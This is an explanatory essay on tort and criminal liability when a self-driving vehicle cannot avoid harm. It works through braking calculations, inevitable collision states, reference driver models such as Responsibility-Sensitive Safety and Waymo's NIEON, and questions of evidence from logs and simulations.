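# Legal liability when an autonomous system cannot avoid causing harm

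## The legal problem and the concepts it requires

Autonomous systems such as self-driving cars sometimes injure people when every action still available would have hurt someone. Liability for these injuries can arise under tort law (the civil law that lets an injured person sue for money) and criminal law. The main questions are who is liable, and how the answer changes if earlier conduct by the system or the company that built it left no harmless option. Most of the law so far concerns road vehicles.

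A driverless taxi is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour past a row of parked vans when a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead. Even if the brakes act at once and slow the taxi by 7 metres per second every second, it needs almost 14 metres to stop, so it reaches the pedestrian at about 26 kilometres per hour. Swerving would hit a cyclist in the next lane. The taxi is in a no-safe-option state, which means that every action still open to it harms someone. Engineers use a related term, inevitable collision state, for a state from which every possible future path ends in a collision.

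Goodall (2014) explained in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that better engineering will make situations where harm is unavoidable rarer but will not eliminate them. At 100 kilometres per hour, a passenger car takes three seconds to stop and a loaded lorry takes eight, and nobody can predict what every nearby road user will do for that long. A car that evaded every conceivable threat would constantly have to take evasive action in response to ordinary manoeuvres, which is itself dangerous.

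### Reducing a harm and choosing who bears it

If the street is too narrow for the autonomous taxi to swerve, it can only brake. It will still hit the pedestrian, but braking can reduce the force of the impact. Protecting her doesn't endanger anyone else, so the dispute afterwards is mostly about the technical question of whether the taxi braked as early and as hard as it could have.

Swerving to spare the pedestrian would now injure the cyclist, who was in no danger until the taxi turned towards him. Good braking does not settle which of the two should bear the harm, and a lawyer defending the swerve would have to argue necessity, the defence for causing one harm in order to prevent another. Goodall made a similar distinction about risk. Someone must decide how much risk is acceptable, and then how to apportion it among the people affected.

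Real cases often mix the two. Hard braking reduces the harm to the pedestrian but may throw a passenger forward or cause a motorcyclist to hit the back of the car. In the philosophers' trolley problem, a person must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Goodall also pointed out that this problem is too easy in one respect, because the outcome of each option is known. The taxi's computer has only probabilities, including the probability that the shape in the next lane is a cyclist.

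### When the fault occurred

A court that looked only at the final 10 metres might find nothing to criticise. But at 40 kilometres per hour, the same brakes would have stopped the taxi in just under 9 metres, short of the pedestrian. Fault may therefore lie in any of several periods.

Design and deployment come first, months or years before the crash. The company selected the sensors, trained and tested the software, set the taxi's speeds beside parked vehicles, and decided which streets it would serve. The approach to the danger begins when a careful observer would have noticed a reason for caution on this trip, such as a row of vans that could hide a pedestrian. The last seconds run from the pedestrian's appearance to the impact, and fault in this period would mean braking late or swerving without justification.

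Lawyers use the term "prior fault" for fault in earlier conduct that brought about an emergency. In an ordinary car, the driver is responsible for how the car was driven before the emergency, and the engineers are responsible for its design. In a driverless taxi, the design determines the speed before the emergency, so a complaint about either one easily becomes a complaint about the other. Much of the argument about autonomous systems concerns how far back in time prior fault can extend.

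Movement after the impact may form a fourth period. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law paper on tracing culpability in AI systems, discusses the crash of a Cruise robotaxi in October 2023. According to the regulator's suspension order, the car "traveled approximately 20 feet and reached a speed of 7 mph" with a pedestrian underneath it. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software that controlled them after a collision. Even if nobody could have prevented the first impact in such a case, someone may still be liable for the further injuries that the later movement caused.

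### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

Negligence is the usual civil claim after a road crash. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that he breached it by acting carelessly, that she suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. She must prove these on the balance of probabilities, meaning that they are more likely than not to be true.

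Causation has two steps. First, the injury must be one that would not have happened but for the breach. Second, the link between them must be direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm. The but-for step is harder to apply in a no-safe-option state. Suppose the taxi's brakes acted half a second late. The collision would have happened anyway, but the delay raised the speed of impact from about 26 to about 44 kilometres per hour. The pedestrian can still claim for any extra injury that the higher speed caused.

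Harm caused by an autonomous system can be legally foreseeable even if nobody can explain why the system failed. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the hypothetical example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The makers had tested it rigorously, and nobody can find out why it failed. They could argue that the injury was unforeseeable, but this argument is weak because even a very small risk can count as foreseeable, and the exact mechanism need not be foreseeable. They have a better argument that they breached no duty because they took every reasonable precaution. If that defence succeeds and the infant's family has no other successful claim, the family bears the loss, which writers on the subject call a liability gap. The Commission rightly adds that such gaps are not peculiar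 to AI, since humans also cause plenty of harm for which nobody is liable.

Negligence is an awkward concept to apply to a computer. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on modelling traffic rules for autonomous vehicles, notes that the word denotes carelessness or inattention, which are states of human minds. A claimant therefore has to find carelessness among the people who designed, tested or ran the system, which can be hard when there are hundreds of them.

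Strict liability avoids the search, at least in principle, because it does not depend on proof of carelessness. Its main form here is product liability. The claimant must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused her injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) defines the field as covering injury to a buyer or a third party, so the pedestrian can bring a claim without having bought anything. *Self-Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations*, a survey by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives examples of defects a claimant might allege. A faulty sensor would be a manufacturing defect, an algorithm that fails to predict how pedestrians behave would be a design defect, and poor disclosure of the conditions in which the system can drive would be a failure to warn.

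In practice, this liability is only partly strict. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how American product liability has moved back towards negligence for design and warning defects, so that a claimant alleging a bad design must identify a reasonable alternative. The pedestrian's lawyers would need to show that the maker could have built, for instance, software that slows to 40 beside parked vans. If no feasible design would have prevented the crash or made it less severe, her claim is weak.

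The pedestrian's own conduct also affects how much she can recover. Under comparative fault, a court divides the loss according to each party's share of the blame. If her injuries are worth $1 million and a jury puts 30 per cent of the blame on her for stepping out without looking, she recovers $700,000. Some American states bar the claim altogether if her share is large enough. The English equivalent is contributory negligence, which Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) treats as a partial defence in AI claims. Courts also divide blame among defendants. In August 2025 a jury held Tesla partially liable for a 2019 crash. FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks* cites this and other recent cases as a warning to makers of driverless lorries.

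### Criminal liability, justification and excuse

Criminal liability serves a different purpose, which is punishment. The state prosecutes and must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. To convict someone in England of causing death by careless driving, for example, a prosecutor must prove both that the driving was careless and that it caused the death. Most offences also require a guilty mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness, and that mind must belong to a person. The Law Commission explains that when the defendant is a company, the court must generally attribute to it the conduct and state of mind of a particular human being. Recklessness requires that the person was aware of a risk and took it unreasonably. When a system has learned its behaviour from data, it is possible that nobody at the company was aware of the risk that led to the harm.

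A defendant who did the prohibited act may still have a defence, which criminal lawyers classify as either a justification or an excuse. A justification makes the act lawful. A driver who flattens a garden fence because it was the only way to miss a child has a good claim to a justification. An excuse leaves the act wrongful but removes the person's blame. A driver who swerves in terror and hits a bystander might claim an excuse based on her terror. Necessity can be either a justification or an excuse, and the difference matters greatly when the defence is applied to a machine.

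### Levels of automation and the possible defendants

Who is a plausible defendant depends on how much of the driving the human was doing. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard reference among engineers, grades vehicles from Level 0, with no automation, to Level 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, while a Level 2 system does both, but a human must supervise throughout. At Levels 3 to 5 an automated driving system performs the whole driving task, and SAE International counts avoiding crashes as part of that system's function. A Level 3 system may still issue a transition demand, which is a request that a human take over within a set time. A Level 4 system needs no human within its set conditions, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. The taxi in the example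 is at Level 4. A court need not follow these engineering categories, but they show where to look first for a defendant.

| Possible defendant | What a victim might allege |
|---|---|
| Maker, including software developers and parts suppliers | A defect in the product, or carelessness in designing and testing it |
| Operator, such as a robotaxi company | Careless choice of streets or weather, bad maintenance, poor remote support |
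| Owner | Skipped repairs or updates; in some countries, liability simply for keeping the vehicle |
| Human supervisor, in the car or at a remote desk | Inattention, or a late or clumsy intervention |
| Insurer | A duty under statute or the policy to pay for the harm |

One company may have several of these roles, as when a robotaxi firm builds, owns and operates its fleet. Unlike the others, the insurer is not accused of causing the crash, but Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes it liable to the victim when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself (Singh and Singh, 2025, *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*).

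Victims of conventional crashes in the United States typically sue drivers in negligence and, according to the National Academies, more often sue manufacturers in strict product liability. Automation encourages them to do both at once. In *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*, Stan (2026) reported that a family sued both the driver and Tesla after a Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy and killed a 76-year-old woman. The family alleged that Tesla's driver assistance was defectively designed. Without a driver, liability shifts towards the companies. A German government commission on automated driving anticipated this in 2017, writing that accountability passes from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that decide on infrastructure and law (quoted in Engineering News' *What’s right and what’s wrong in a world where machines drive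 us*).

### Why the software is not a defendant

The table has no row for the software, although the software did the driving, because a defendant must have legal personality. This is the capacity to hold rights and duties, which human beings have and which statutes give to companies. The Law Commission states that AI systems lack it, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) was written for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law. As summarised by the law firm Freshfields, the paper starts from the same premise and concludes that existing English law can generally allocate responsibility among people and companies without a new regime for AI.

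If a human taxi driver carelessly hits a pedestrian while working, the driver's employer is liable even if the employer did nothing wrong, because the employee committed a tort. Software cannot commit a tort, so nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system itself, a point that Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports from the Taskforce's statement. Under these rules, replacing the driver with a computer removes a claim the pedestrian would have had. She must instead find a defect, a fault of the company's own or a statute that gives her a claim.

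Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws that deny AI legal personhood, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill in March 2026, whose sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion piece, criticises such laws for closing the question permanently but accepts that firms should not be able to pass liability to their software. The Law Commission calls legal personality for AI a potentially radical reform and suggests that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant it.

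### Emergency rules and a response fixed beforehand

A human driver in the taxi's place would have perhaps a second to react. The rules on emergencies developed around people in her position. Because she has no time to think, courts applying the sudden emergency doctrine judge her by what is reasonable for someone facing an unexpected danger, and an excuse in criminal law can make allowance for her fear.

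The taxi's computer also had about a second, but it does not panic, and people had largely fixed its response before the trip began. They worked on it over months and could run simulations and ask for legal advice. Goodall noted in passing that the vehicle, "or the programmer in advance", must decide how much risk to accept.

The word "fixed" needs some care. The Law Commission explains that in older rule-based systems, developers supply the rules and the same input produces the same output. Systems built by machine learning take their behaviour from training data and are harder to predict. The taxi company's engineers may never have considered a pedestrian, a van and a cyclist in this arrangement. Even so, the car's response looks more like a policy than a reflex, because the company chose how to train the system, what to test and when to release it, and may have put the same software in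 every car of its fleet.

The German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) states that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably, and that such judgments do not readily convert into general rules for programmers, because courts make them afterwards and in light of the special circumstances. On that view, a taxi company cannot rely on the excuse available to a frightened driver, and would need a justification for the response it built into its cars.

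## How it is established that a crash was unavoidable

A company needs a justification or an excuse for its vehicle's response only if the vehicle had no harmless option. Companies sometimes claim this after a crash. When a Zoox robotaxi hit the opening door of a parked car in January 2026, the company said that the robotaxi had tried to avoid the door "but contact was unavoidable". *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, by the safety engineer Koopman, objects to describing crashes this way. A crash that was unavoidable one second before impact may have been avoidable ten seconds before, so anyone checking such a claim has to ask when the analysis starts.

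### What "unavoidable" means

The idea of an inevitable collision state comes from robotics, where Fraichard and Asama introduced it in *Inevitable collision states*. In symbols, a state is an inevitable collision state if

$$\forall u\ \exists t\ \exists i:\ A(u,t)\cap B_i(t)\neq\emptyset$$

Here *u* is any sequence of steering and braking commands that the vehicle could carry out, *A(u,t)* is the space the vehicle would occupy at time *t* under those commands, and *B_i(t)* is the space obstacle *i* occupies at that time. The formula means that every such sequence leads the vehicle to overlap an obstacle at some time.

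Whether a crash was unavoidable depends on the moment chosen for the analysis, because that determines the vehicle's position and speed. It also depends on which manoeuvres count as possible and on how everyone else would move. A car that cannot stop in 10 metres might have stopped easily in 30, and steering may avoid a crash that braking cannot.

Engineers who test driving software have to define explicitly what counts as an unavoidable collision. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of how driving software reacts to hazards in its path, counts a collision as unavoidable if braking at any constant rate up to 8 m/s² along the car's path would not prevent it. Such collisions occurred only in tests with a look-ahead of half a second, where they made up 22 per cent of the samples in one data set and 28 per cent in the other. The criterion ignores steering, so a swerve might have prevented some of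 these collisions.

Fraichard and Asama wanted to plan a robot's movements so that it would never enter an inevitable collision state, even if an unexpected obstacle appeared. On public roads this is impossible. Goodall's *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014) gives the example of an automated car waiting at a traffic signal with queued vehicles on every side while a distracted lorry driver approaches from behind. The car cannot escape, even with perfect sensors and instant reactions, and it got into this position only by stopping at a red light. Being in an inevitable collision state therefore proves neither earlier fault nor, as the taxi example shows, innocence.

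### The same pedestrian at different speeds

The driverless taxi is again passing parked vans when a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead. Suppose the taxi needs 0.3 seconds before its brakes act and a human driver would need one second. Both then brake at 7 m/s². A vehicle with speed *v*, reaction time *r* and deceleration *b* needs a distance of *vr + v²/(2b)* to stop, and it hits the pedestrian if that distance is more than 10 metres.

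| Speed when she appears | Taxi, reacting in 0.3 s | Human driver, reacting in 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | hits her at about 38 km/h | hits her at 50 km/h |
| 40 km/h | hits her at about 20 km/h | hits her at 40 km/h |
| 30 km/h | stops in about 7.5 m | hits her at about 24 km/h |
| 20 km/h | stops in about 3.9 m | stops in about 7.8 m |

At 40 km/h the taxi travels 3.3 metres before its brakes act, which leaves 6.7 metres to slow down. The human driver takes one second to react, travels 11.1 metres in that time, and reaches the pedestrian without having braked. At 30 km/h the taxi stops 2.5 metres short of her. The taxi can avoid her at speeds up to about 35.7 km/h, and the human driver can do so up to about 24 km/h.

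Speed matters this much because braking distance grows with its square, so doubling a car's speed quadruples the distance it needs to brake. *The region of inevitable collision*, a textbook section on motion planning, makes the same point about the set of states from which a vehicle can no longer avoid an obstacle.

If the taxi was travelling at 40 km/h, its operator can truthfully say that it could not have stopped once the pedestrian appeared, and that a human driver would have hit her at twice the speed. Her lawyer can reply, also truthfully, that the taxi would have missed her at 35 km/h. They agree about the physics but disagree about whether to judge avoidability from the moment she appeared or from earlier, when the taxi could still have slowed down.

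### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

One way to settle the starting point is to define in advance when a situation becomes dangerous and what each road user must then do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) did this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* with a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which they presented as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driving technology. They aimed for a car that never causes a crash, but accepted that no car can guarantee it will never be in one, since it would have to stay parked to avoid every position where others could hit it.

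The simplest case is a car following another in the same lane. The rear car must keep far enough back that it can stop even if the front car suddenly brakes hard. The minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

where *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula takes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at *a* throughout its response time and then brakes at only *b_r*, while the front car brakes at *b_f*. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

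Suppose one car follows another, both at 50 km/h. The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The safe distance is then about 23 metres. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², the safe distance falls to about 14 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors wanted regulators to choose these values because the values determine what a driver may assume about other people. If a driver had to assume that the car ahead could stop instantly, traffic could hardly flow.

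When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b_r* or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Similar rules cover sideways movement, oncoming traffic and junctions. When another driver breaks the rules, a car must also take evasive action if it can do so while keeping to its proper response towards everyone else. In the taxi example, this rules out a swerve that would endanger the cyclist.

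A road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to respond properly. The obligation to respond begins when the distance first becomes unsafe, which may be well before the crash. So a car that follows too closely for a minute and then brakes perfectly in the last second is still responsible for hitting the car in front. If nothing blocks anyone's view, at least one party to every collision must have broken the rules.

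The model is harder to apply to hidden road users. A driver cannot respond to someone who is out of sight, and a driver who assumed the worst at every blind corner could never pull out of a side road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore let a car exclude "unreasonable" situations, such as a hidden vehicle travelling above some speed limit. They admit that it may then be unclear who is responsible for a crash. In their example, one car follows another at a proper distance. The leading car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the follower hits the stationary vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the leading driver had left room to stop, and the leading driver was not in the crash.

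Similarly, the model lets a driver assume that a child behind a parked car will not suddenly step out. On that assumption, the taxi could pass the vans at 40 km/h, hit the pedestrian and bear no responsibility, even though one of the model's five basic rules is "be careful of areas with limited visibility". Regulators could set stricter limits on what a driver may assume, for instance near schools. Until they do, the model does not specify how slowly a careful driver should pass a row of vans.

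### Reference drivers and preventable crashes

Regulators have also compared the system with a hypothetical competent driver. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) discusses a regulatory clause under which an automated driving system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Applying the clause requires determining which collisions a competent human could prevent. The paper calls this an important research topic, which suggests that it is unresolved.

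UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, uses a "careful and competent" driver as its benchmark. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) defines carefulness as noticing risks in time and competence as driving skill, especially in critical situations. A reference driver model expresses these qualities as numbers. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists the parameters of the regulation's Fuzzy Safety Model. The driver in that model takes 0.75 seconds to react, brakes comfortably at 4 m/s² and brakes at 6 m/s² at most.

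"Fuzzy" means that the driver brakes by degrees. At each instant the model calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score measures whether the car could stop if the other vehicle braked hard, and the critical score measures how imminent a collision is. While the critical score is zero, the driver brakes at the proactive score times 4 m/s². Once the critical score rises above zero, the driver brakes at 4 m/s², plus the critical score times 2 m/s². A proactive score of 0.5 alone produces gentle braking of 2 m/s², while a critical score of 0.5 produces 5 m/s². After the 0.75-second delay, full braking takes about another half-second to build up.

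Xiao and colleagues use this reference driver to decide which crashes to attribute to an automated system. They replay the crash with the other vehicle's movements unchanged and put the reference driver in control of the automated car's speed. If the system crashed and the reference driver would not have, they attribute the crash to the system.

They also give a formal definition of preventability. A crash is preventable if at least one physically possible way of controlling the car would have avoided it. It is preventable by braking if some pattern of braking along the car's original path would have done so. A third measure records whether the reference driver would have avoided it. With each measure equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no,

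$$\text{Prev}_{\text{reference}}\ \le\ \text{Prev}_{\text{braking}}\ \le\ \text{Prev}_{\text{any}}$$

If the reference driver would have avoided the crash, the crash was preventable, because that driver's braking is one possible way of controlling the car. But if the reference driver would also have crashed, a better driver might still have avoided it by braking harder, reacting sooner or steering. A company that shows the reference driver would have crashed has therefore shown that its system met a standard, but not that the crash was unavoidable.

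Whether a crash counts as unavoidable also depends on the choice of reference driver. Xiao and colleagues generated 408 simulated crashes from urban driving data and judged each one by three models. The Fuzzy Safety Model would have avoided 88.7 per cent of them, a Japanese careful-driver model 79.7 per cent, and a driver following Responsibility-Sensitive Safety 97.1 per cent. All three would have avoided 73.8 per cent, and none would have avoided 2.2 per cent. Only one or two of the models would have avoided the remaining 24 per cent. These figures are no guide to real crashes, since the method deliberately looks for ones that a careful driver would avoid. But they suggest that two expert witnesses could disagree about many cases without either making a mistake.

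The method has limits that matter for the taxi. Its reference drivers only brake, which partly explains why the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided just 57.5 per cent of crashes at roundabouts, where vehicles approach from the side. The study included only vehicles, and Xiao and colleagues say that pedestrians and cyclists would need their own assumptions about movement and responsibility.

Another limit is that the replay keeps the automated car's recorded speed until the reference driver starts to brake. In Xiao and colleagues' implementation of the Fuzzy Safety Model, the driver does nothing until a slower vehicle ahead is already moving sideways towards the car. If the taxi approached the vans at 40 km/h, so does the reference driver. With a delay of 0.75 seconds, that driver would hit the pedestrian at more than 39 km/h, and the attribution rule would clear the taxi without any check on whether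 40 km/h was too fast.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, developed its own reference driver, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). This driver is sober, alert and already looking in the right direction. Few human drivers manage this all the time, so the benchmark is demanding in that respect.

According to The Robot Report, NIEON's reaction time depends on how the situation develops, and Waymo measures it from the moment something in the surroundings first surprises the driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how researchers fitted a straight line to data on attentive human drivers, relating their response time to the "ramp-up time" of the conflict. People respond faster when the ramp-up is shorter. Waymo can make the benchmark stricter by lowering the whole line, which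 is similar to comparing its system with quicker drivers. It uses a lower line for conflicts with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users than for conflicts with vehicles.

The system passes if it avoids collisions well enough compared with NIEON in the same situations. Waymo (2022) reported that, in simulations that began with a conflict, NIEON prevented 62.5 per cent of crashes and Waymo's system prevented 75 per cent. This is good evidence that Waymo's system responds well to emergencies, but some of the crashes it did not prevent may have been avoidable before the conflict began.

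Waymo's *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) tests the system in reconstructed fatal collisions. It separates a road user's ability to avoid entering a conflict from their response once a conflict has begun, and uses NIEON to measure the response.

### Caution before the danger is visible

Koopman argues that this leaves out much of what makes a driver careful. He thinks the comparison should be with a careful and competent human who adjusts to the risks of the situation, rather than with a machine that drives at the speed limit until it detects an imminent collision. Someone who has just parked in a busy shopping street will probably open the door soon, so a careful driver might slow down or move over before it opens. Koopman makes the same argument about a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica that month. Waymo said the child had "suddenly"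 entered the road from behind a tall SUV, and he replies that it is unclear how else a pedestrian could appear from behind one.

He still calls conflict-based reference driver models useful, but says they don't cover a failure to react to a high-risk setting. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, had made a similar point about the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Another vehicle had thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked hard, but arguably it could have driven more defensively and perhaps avoided hitting her.

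Koopman is right that a calculation which starts when the pedestrian appears cannot show that the approach was careful. But the taxi example shows that his comparison with a careful human can favour either driver. The taxi, travelling at 40 km/h, hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h. A cautious human who had slowed to 30 would still hit her at about 24, because humans take longer to react. The human would have to be going below about 28 km/h to do less harm than the taxi, and about 24 or less to miss her altogether. Whether a careful human would have done better therefore depends on how much such a driver slows down beside parked vans, which varies with driving habits and road conditions and cannot be worked out from a braking formula. Koopman's objection is stronger if the taxi is compared with what it could have done itself, since slowing to 35 would have been enough to miss her.

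A reference driver could also be too careful. The 2023 survey of driver models warns that an excessively cautious reference would make automated vehicles less useful for getting around. For example, a taxi that slowed to walking pace beside every parked van would hit very few pedestrians, but it would delay its passengers and the traffic behind it.

Waymo has not answered Koopman by name, but its newer model addresses part of his objection. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced ReD (Reference Driver), developed with researchers at Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a driver would react, while ReD also models how the driver updates beliefs about other road users and chooses between braking and swerving. Waymo says ReD can represent "proactive avoidance", in which a competent driver anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict.

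The published tests do not yet show this for a hidden pedestrian. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) describe the research behind ReD in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Their simulated driver prefers to keep a safety margin and avoids situations where a collision could become unavoidable, such as following another car too closely. They compared it with human drivers when a car ahead brakes, when an oncoming vehicle cuts across the lane and when a driver at a junction fails to give way. They adjusted the model's settings by hand for the first two cases. It then reproduced human responses at the junction without further adjustment. In all these tests the danger came from another vehicle.

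An earlier model by Engström and colleagues comes closer to the taxi's problem. In *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023), a simulated driver approaches a large parked vehicle at the speed limit of 36 km/h. If the driver believes there is a 20 per cent chance of a pedestrian behind the vehicle, it slows down, then speeds up again once it can see that nobody is there. If the driver can also move sideways in the lane, it moves left and can see behind the vehicle about a second sooner. A driver that is wrongly certain that nobody is there keeps going at about the speed limit. The paper compares this driver to a novice or drunk driver.

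So researchers can build caution about hidden people into a reference driver. But these simulations were demonstrations, and they did not establish how much human drivers slow down or how much they should. The amount of slowing also depends heavily on the 20 per cent chance, which the researchers assumed. For most parked vans the true chance is surely far lower, which would justify less slowing. If a court used such a model, the dispute over whether the taxi was careful would partly be about what this number should be.

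Software tests can also separate the two kinds of failure. *OnCue* (2026), a method for generating dangerous scenarios with hidden road users, divides its tests into "Reactive" ones, where the vehicle still has a chance to avoid the crash after the person comes into view, and "Anticipatory" ones, where it must act earlier. In an Anticipatory test, a vehicle that reacts quickly can still be criticized for how it approached the hazard. The legal effect of carelessness before an emergency is a separate question, but a court can consider it only if someone has examined the approach as well as the final second before the crash.

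### Logs, simulations and the burden of proof

Any reconstruction needs accurate times and distances. At 40 km/h the taxi needs about 12.2 metres to stop, including the distance it travels while reacting. If the pedestrian first came into view 12.2 metres ahead instead of 10, the taxi could have avoided her. An error in the log of about two metres, which the taxi covers in a fifth of a second, could therefore reverse the conclusion.

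It also matters what "first seen" means in the log, because a pedestrian may be visible to a camera before the driving software takes her into account. *OnCue* gives the example of LatentDriver, a program that receives only a cropped portion of the scene, so a visible person can enter its input late. A company that measured the time available from when its software registered the pedestrian would be counting a defect in the software as part of the emergency. One program's failure to avoid a crash also does not show that no program could have avoided it. In the Reactive tests, a simple planner collided with pedestrians only 6.5 per cent of the time, while two others missed many of the chances to avoid a collision that remained after the person appeared.

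To judge whether a crash was avoidable, investigators need to simulate what would have happened if the car had acted differently, because logs record only what did happen. If the simulated car brakes earlier, the driver behind it may have to brake too. Xiao and colleagues keep the other vehicle's movements fixed, which is simple but sometimes unrealistic. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo instead replaced the recorded movements of other road users with predictions from its own models of how people avoid collisions. Waymo calibrated these models on real collisions and near-collisions, but the models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

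Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving software. A simulator might accurately predict the crash rate of one version of the software but fail on the next, because the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers in a way nobody modelled. This is a serious problem when trying to prove that a fleet is safe over billions of miles. It is less serious for a single crash, because only a few seconds are in question and, as the Waymo paper reasonably argues, human behaviour is easier to model over so short a time. Even so, both sides' experts should be able to change the assumptions and rerun the simulation.

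The company usually holds the evidence needed to check whether a crash was unavoidable. Koopman notes that Zoox did not release video of the car-door collision, so the public will probably never know whether someone was visible in the parked car. Waymo had to report the Santa Monica crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, because the child was injured. The regulator will probably see the video too. Koopman advises giving companies no credit for caution they have not claimed, on the reasonable assumption that they tell the most favourable story they can. Waymo has released the research code behind ReD, but only under a non-commercial licence for research, teaching, personal experimentation and scientific publication. It is not clear that the licence covers an expert paid to testify for an injured pedestrian.

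Fleet statistics cannot establish whether a particular crash was unavoidable. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo found 94 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse over more than 220 million miles without a human driver, and adds that inconsistent reporting leaves no common standard for comparing companies. Even if everyone accepts the figure, it is an average, and a fleet can be much safer than human drivers and still include a taxi that passed a particular row of vans too fast.

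In an ordinary negligence claim, the pedestrian has the burden of proof, so the company does not have to prove that the crash was unavoidable. In practice, she has to show that a reasonable approach or response would have prevented the collision or made it less severe. A reference driver that avoids the crash is strong evidence for her, but if the reference driver also crashes, the question remains open, which favours the defendant, especially in a criminal trial.

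A claimant can ask the court to order disclosure of the logs, and she should request those covering the whole approach as well as the final seconds. She will also need an expert to interpret them. Without the records from before the taxi reached the vans, she may be able to prove only that it braked very well.

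## Whose conduct is judged: the company, the product or the computer as driver

Proof that the taxi braked very well would defeat some of the pedestrian's possible claims and barely affect others. If she alleges that the company was careless, the court examines decisions people made months before the trip. If she alleges a defective design, the court compares the software with other software the company could have built. If the law lets her treat the computer as a driver, the court examines how the car drove down that street. She may be able to bring several of these claims together, but each needs different evidence.

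### Carelessness by the company

A company that puts driverless cars on public roads creates a risk of physical harm, so it ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care to the people around them. For an injured pedestrian, establishing this duty is easier than identifying a decision that a reasonable company would have made differently.

She might criticise the design, because engineers let the taxi pass parked vans at 40 km/h. She might say that the company never tested the software with people stepping out from between vans, or that it should not have opened the service on this street. If staff had ignored reports of near misses there, she could also allege poor supervision.

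Causation is easiest to prove for the speed, since the taxi would have missed her if it had been travelling at 35. It is harder to prove for the testing, because she has to show that the missing test would have revealed the problem and that the company would then have corrected it before her accident.

Casey's *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019) cites the tort scholar Mark Geistfeld for the rule that, in most American states, a manufacturer would have to keep testing until the cost of more testing exceeds the safety benefit. A company could reasonably skip testing one exact arrangement of pedestrian, van and cyclist because it is so rare, but it would find it much harder to justify having no tests of hidden pedestrians at all.

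### A defective design

A design claim doesn't require the pedestrian to find out who at the company was careless. American courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, it is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a different design would have reduced the danger enough to justify that design's cost and drawbacks.

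Consumer expectations are a good guide to obvious failures, such as a taxi that accelerates towards a pedestrian, but they help less when the taxi has no safe option. Few people have a settled expectation about whether a taxi should swerve towards a cyclist, and some jurors may expect a computer never to hit anyone. Skadden's *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019) points out that product liability law generally accepts that no product can be completely safe.

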